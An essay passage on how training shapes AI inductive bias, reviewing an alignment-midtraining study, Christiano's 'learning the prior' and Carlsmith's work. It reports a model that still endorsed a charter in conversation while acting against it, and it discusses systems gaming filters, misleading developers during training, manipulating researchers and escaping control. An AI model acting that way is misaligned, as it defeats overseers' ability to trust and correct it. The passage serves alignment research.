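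*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested such a prior on deliberately ambiguous examples. A model had to choose one of five ships for a trading run, and could either pick the cheapest or follow a charter with seven rules. The researchers trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. Both copies then got 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice.

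The documents determined which motive each model usually followed. When the motives conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second maximized profit 92% of the time. This comes close to directly demonstrating that designers can set a learner's bias and so decide which of two rules it learns from ambiguous examples.

The effect was fragile, though. After the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favored the opposite motive, the first model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second maximized profit 46% of the time. In conversation, the first model still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so a developer who only asked about its values would have missed the change.

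A sensible Bayesian learner would also have changed its conclusion here. All 164 examples that separated the motives favored profit. If each did so by 19 to 1, as with the 5% error rate used earlier, their combined odds of more than 10²⁰⁹ to 1 would overwhelm almost any prior. The documents may still have created a bias, but the result shows that a bias which settles ties can't protect a model from systematic mistakes in the few examples that aren't ties. When Baines and colleagues included equal numbers of examples favoring each motive, both the charter and the profit preferences still weakened.

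Rules that the examples don't demonstrate are a harder test, because the model can learn them only from the documents. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's rules, and the other two appeared only in the documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version trained on unrelated documents. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced documents showing dispatchers applying the two rules with general descriptions of them.

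The two studies seem to disagree about whether such a bias survives reinforcement learning. In Anthropic's experiments, the benefit persisted. In the trading task, a model trained by reinforcement learning without a reasoning step came to prefer profit, whether or not it had read about the charter. With a reasoning step, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest ship. One likely reason for the difference is that Anthropic rewarded behavior that agreed with its documents, while the trading rewards were consistent with both following the charter and seeking profit. Baines and colleagues caution that their methods may not match those of leading companies.

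A document can state a principle for a model to follow, but the model still has to extend it to cases the document doesn't describe. "Delete only what I would approve deleting" is a good instruction, but an assistant may be able to recite it without applying it to a message from the bank. How the assistant applies the instruction depends on what it learned before reading it.

### Borrowing a human prior

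Paul Christiano has proposed getting the prior from people directly, an approach he calls "learning the prior". He thinks a neural network starts with a worse prior than people have. He is partly concerned that a network under pressure to predict well may develop an internal reasoner with a better prior, and that this reasoner could have its own goals and generalize in ways people wouldn't endorse.

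The proposal puts the assumptions into a text Z that people can read. For a mailbox, Z might describe what the owner cares about, how banks contact their customers, and how to weigh an unfamiliar sender. People judge how plausible Z is, which gives Prior(Z). For each past message x with the owner's decision y, people also judge how likely y would be if Z were true. The best text is the one with the highest score:

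score(Z) = log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

People then use the winning text to predict decisions about new messages. Nobody could make all these judgments by hand, so neural networks learn to imitate them.

Suppose text A says the owner made the 20 deletions because newsletters bore her, and text B says she made them because she never wants to hear from anyone she hasn't written to. Both make the deletions equally likely, so the examples don't favor either one. If people find A 50 times as plausible, that preference decides in favor of A. People who accept A would keep the bank's warning, and the owner can read A and correct it.

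An imitating network has a bias too, but it doesn't have to generalize from 20 deletions to a different kind of mail. The aim is to use each network only on the kind of judgment it was trained on, where the guarantees of learning theory apply. Those guarantees concern average error, so the network might still overrate a rare text, and the search for the highest score could select that text because of the error.

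Useful texts may also be far too long for a person to judge. Christiano suggests having AI systems help people break the judgment into parts, or having two systems debate it in front of a person. The proposal then depends on those systems reaching the conclusions that people would reach with more time. It also doesn't guarantee that a trained network honestly imitates people rather than giving the expected answers for some other reason. The design is theoretical and has no measured results like those from the mazes or the trading task.

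### Practice on human rules

A more automatic way to copy a human prior is to train a network on many small learning tasks. In each task, a program picks a rule, shows the network a few examples and tests it on other cases. Designers choose how often each rule comes up. In Tenenbaum's number game, "powers of two" might be the rule in many tasks and "powers of two except 32" in very few.

The collection of training tasks sets the network's prior because of how the network is scored. Suppose its loss on each answer is −log p, where p is the probability it gave the correct answer. Over many tasks, its average loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often each answer is correct among tasks with the same examples. If the ordinary rule generates 99 of every 100 tasks that show 16, 8, 2 and 64, and the exception generates the other one, the best prediction gives 32 a probability of 0.99.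 The designers set that number through their choice of tasks, without writing it into the network.

Designers need to know which rules people prefer before they can choose the frequencies. The number game has a fixed range and a short list of natural rules, but a mailbox has neither. The designers could instead train the network on the 500 real mailboxes without listing any rules, but its original bias would then determine how it extends what it learned to owners and messages unlike those in the collection.

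The grid puzzles illustrate the risk. They are designed to reflect human preferences among rules about as deliberately as any tasks are, but GPT-5.2's trouble with unfamiliar symbols suggests that a model may learn to apply those preferences only to puzzles in the usual format.

### Concepts on reflection

Human preferences about familiar cases may not be enough to guide an AI in cases that no one has considered. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith proposes training AI systems to extend concepts the way people do when they stop to think. He expects advanced systems to know how to reason this way, so the aim is mainly to get them to do it.

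He suggests fairly ordinary machine learning. Developers would collect excellent examples of people applying a principle to a new case while making a real decision, which he thinks would be more useful than academic papers. Skilled people would evaluate the systems' reasoning, since people can often recognize good reasoning they couldn't have produced, and AI assistance would then help evaluate reasoning that is too hard for people to evaluate alone. Developers would also let systems reflect on their own principles in a contained setting, watch where the reflection leads, and build tools for inspecting the process.

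Carlsmith uses manipulation to show why asking people isn't always enough. A very capable system may face choices about influencing people that it can't explain to them, or that leave no time for a question. It may also predict that people would approve a plan described one way and reject the same plan described another way, so choosing how to ask is already a choice about manipulation. The email assistant could face a small version of this if its owner would say yes to "Shall I clear out some clutter?" but no to "Shall I delete 300 messages you haven't read?"

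A commenter on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* doubts that these methods will work. Feedback from people is slow and expensive, and philosophy has no trustworthy final check on whether that feedback is right. Human evaluations may fail when a much more capable system optimizes its answers to pass them, and the commenter finds the results published so far on AI-assisted evaluation underwhelming. A system might also seem philosophically competent while lacking something important, and it could be too late to stop by the time anyone noticed.

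The commenter's last objection is that people disagree so much about philosophy that many of them must be wrong, which leaves developers with no acceptable target. Developers would seemingly have to impose one tradition on everybody, reproduce the whole range of disagreement, or find some compromise. Another reader worries that it would be a mistake to build the usual back-and-forth between principles and intuitions into the definition of human-like philosophy.

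These objections seem strongest against the idea that "what people would endorse on reflection" has a single answer. Someone has to decide who reflects, for how long, and by what method. A system that learns this from examples of good reflection again needs a prior over priors, because several methods of reflection may fit the same examples but give different answers in a new case.

### How much agreement is enough?

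Perhaps a machine doesn't need exactly the right bias. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that a system with strange motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behavior in training. The second AI is safe if the two concepts also agree closely enough in the dangerous situations it meets. Similarly, two people may disagree about honesty in bizarre hypothetical cases and both be trustworthy.

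Carlsmith responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the strange motivations of AI systems will lead to catastrophe. He thinks their worry sometimes amounts to the point that "there are too many functions that fit the limited data". He replies that this point applies equally to image classifiers, which recognize plenty of cats in unfamiliar pictures despite making mistakes that no person would make. He is right that underdetermination alone doesn't predict failure, since some biases are good enough.

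How closely the learned concept must match the intended one depends on how the system uses it. Suppose honesty and schmonesty differ on one possible message in a million. An assistant that writes 10,000 ordinary messages and checks each one against schmonesty has about a 1% chance of writing any message on which they differ. If it instead searches ten million drafts for the one that scores highest on schmonesty, the concepts will differ on about ten of them, and one of those ten may well score highest. Carlsmith therefore wants such concepts to work as filters that reject bad actions, rather than as quantities to maximize.

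Yudkowsky argues that a machine built to maximize paperclips would end up making borderline objects that it counts as paperclips and people don't. Designers could tell it to ask us whether each object is a paperclip, but then it would look for borderline cases of "ask", "us" and "say yes". Carlsmith replies that a concept only has to withstand as much optimization as the system applies to it.

Another goal can put the same pressure on a filter. A system that has to make money without lying may search for the most profitable statement that doesn't quite count as a lie. Carlsmith considers this one of the biggest problems for his approach. He also sets aside the possibility that a system behaves well in training just to mislead its developers, and assumes that the training data are accurate. Even with these assumptions, he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on systems that are smarter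 than people and have alien motives.

Carlsmith's plan is to begin with systems that reliably avoid obvious offenses, such as killing people or escaping their developers' control, which a rough concept is enough to rule out. Those systems could then help people work out the subtler cases. He acknowledges that manipulation doesn't fit this order well, because a system able to help with the research may already be able to manipulate the researchers. Its concept of manipulation would need to agree closely with theirs before they could safely rely on its help in improving that concept.
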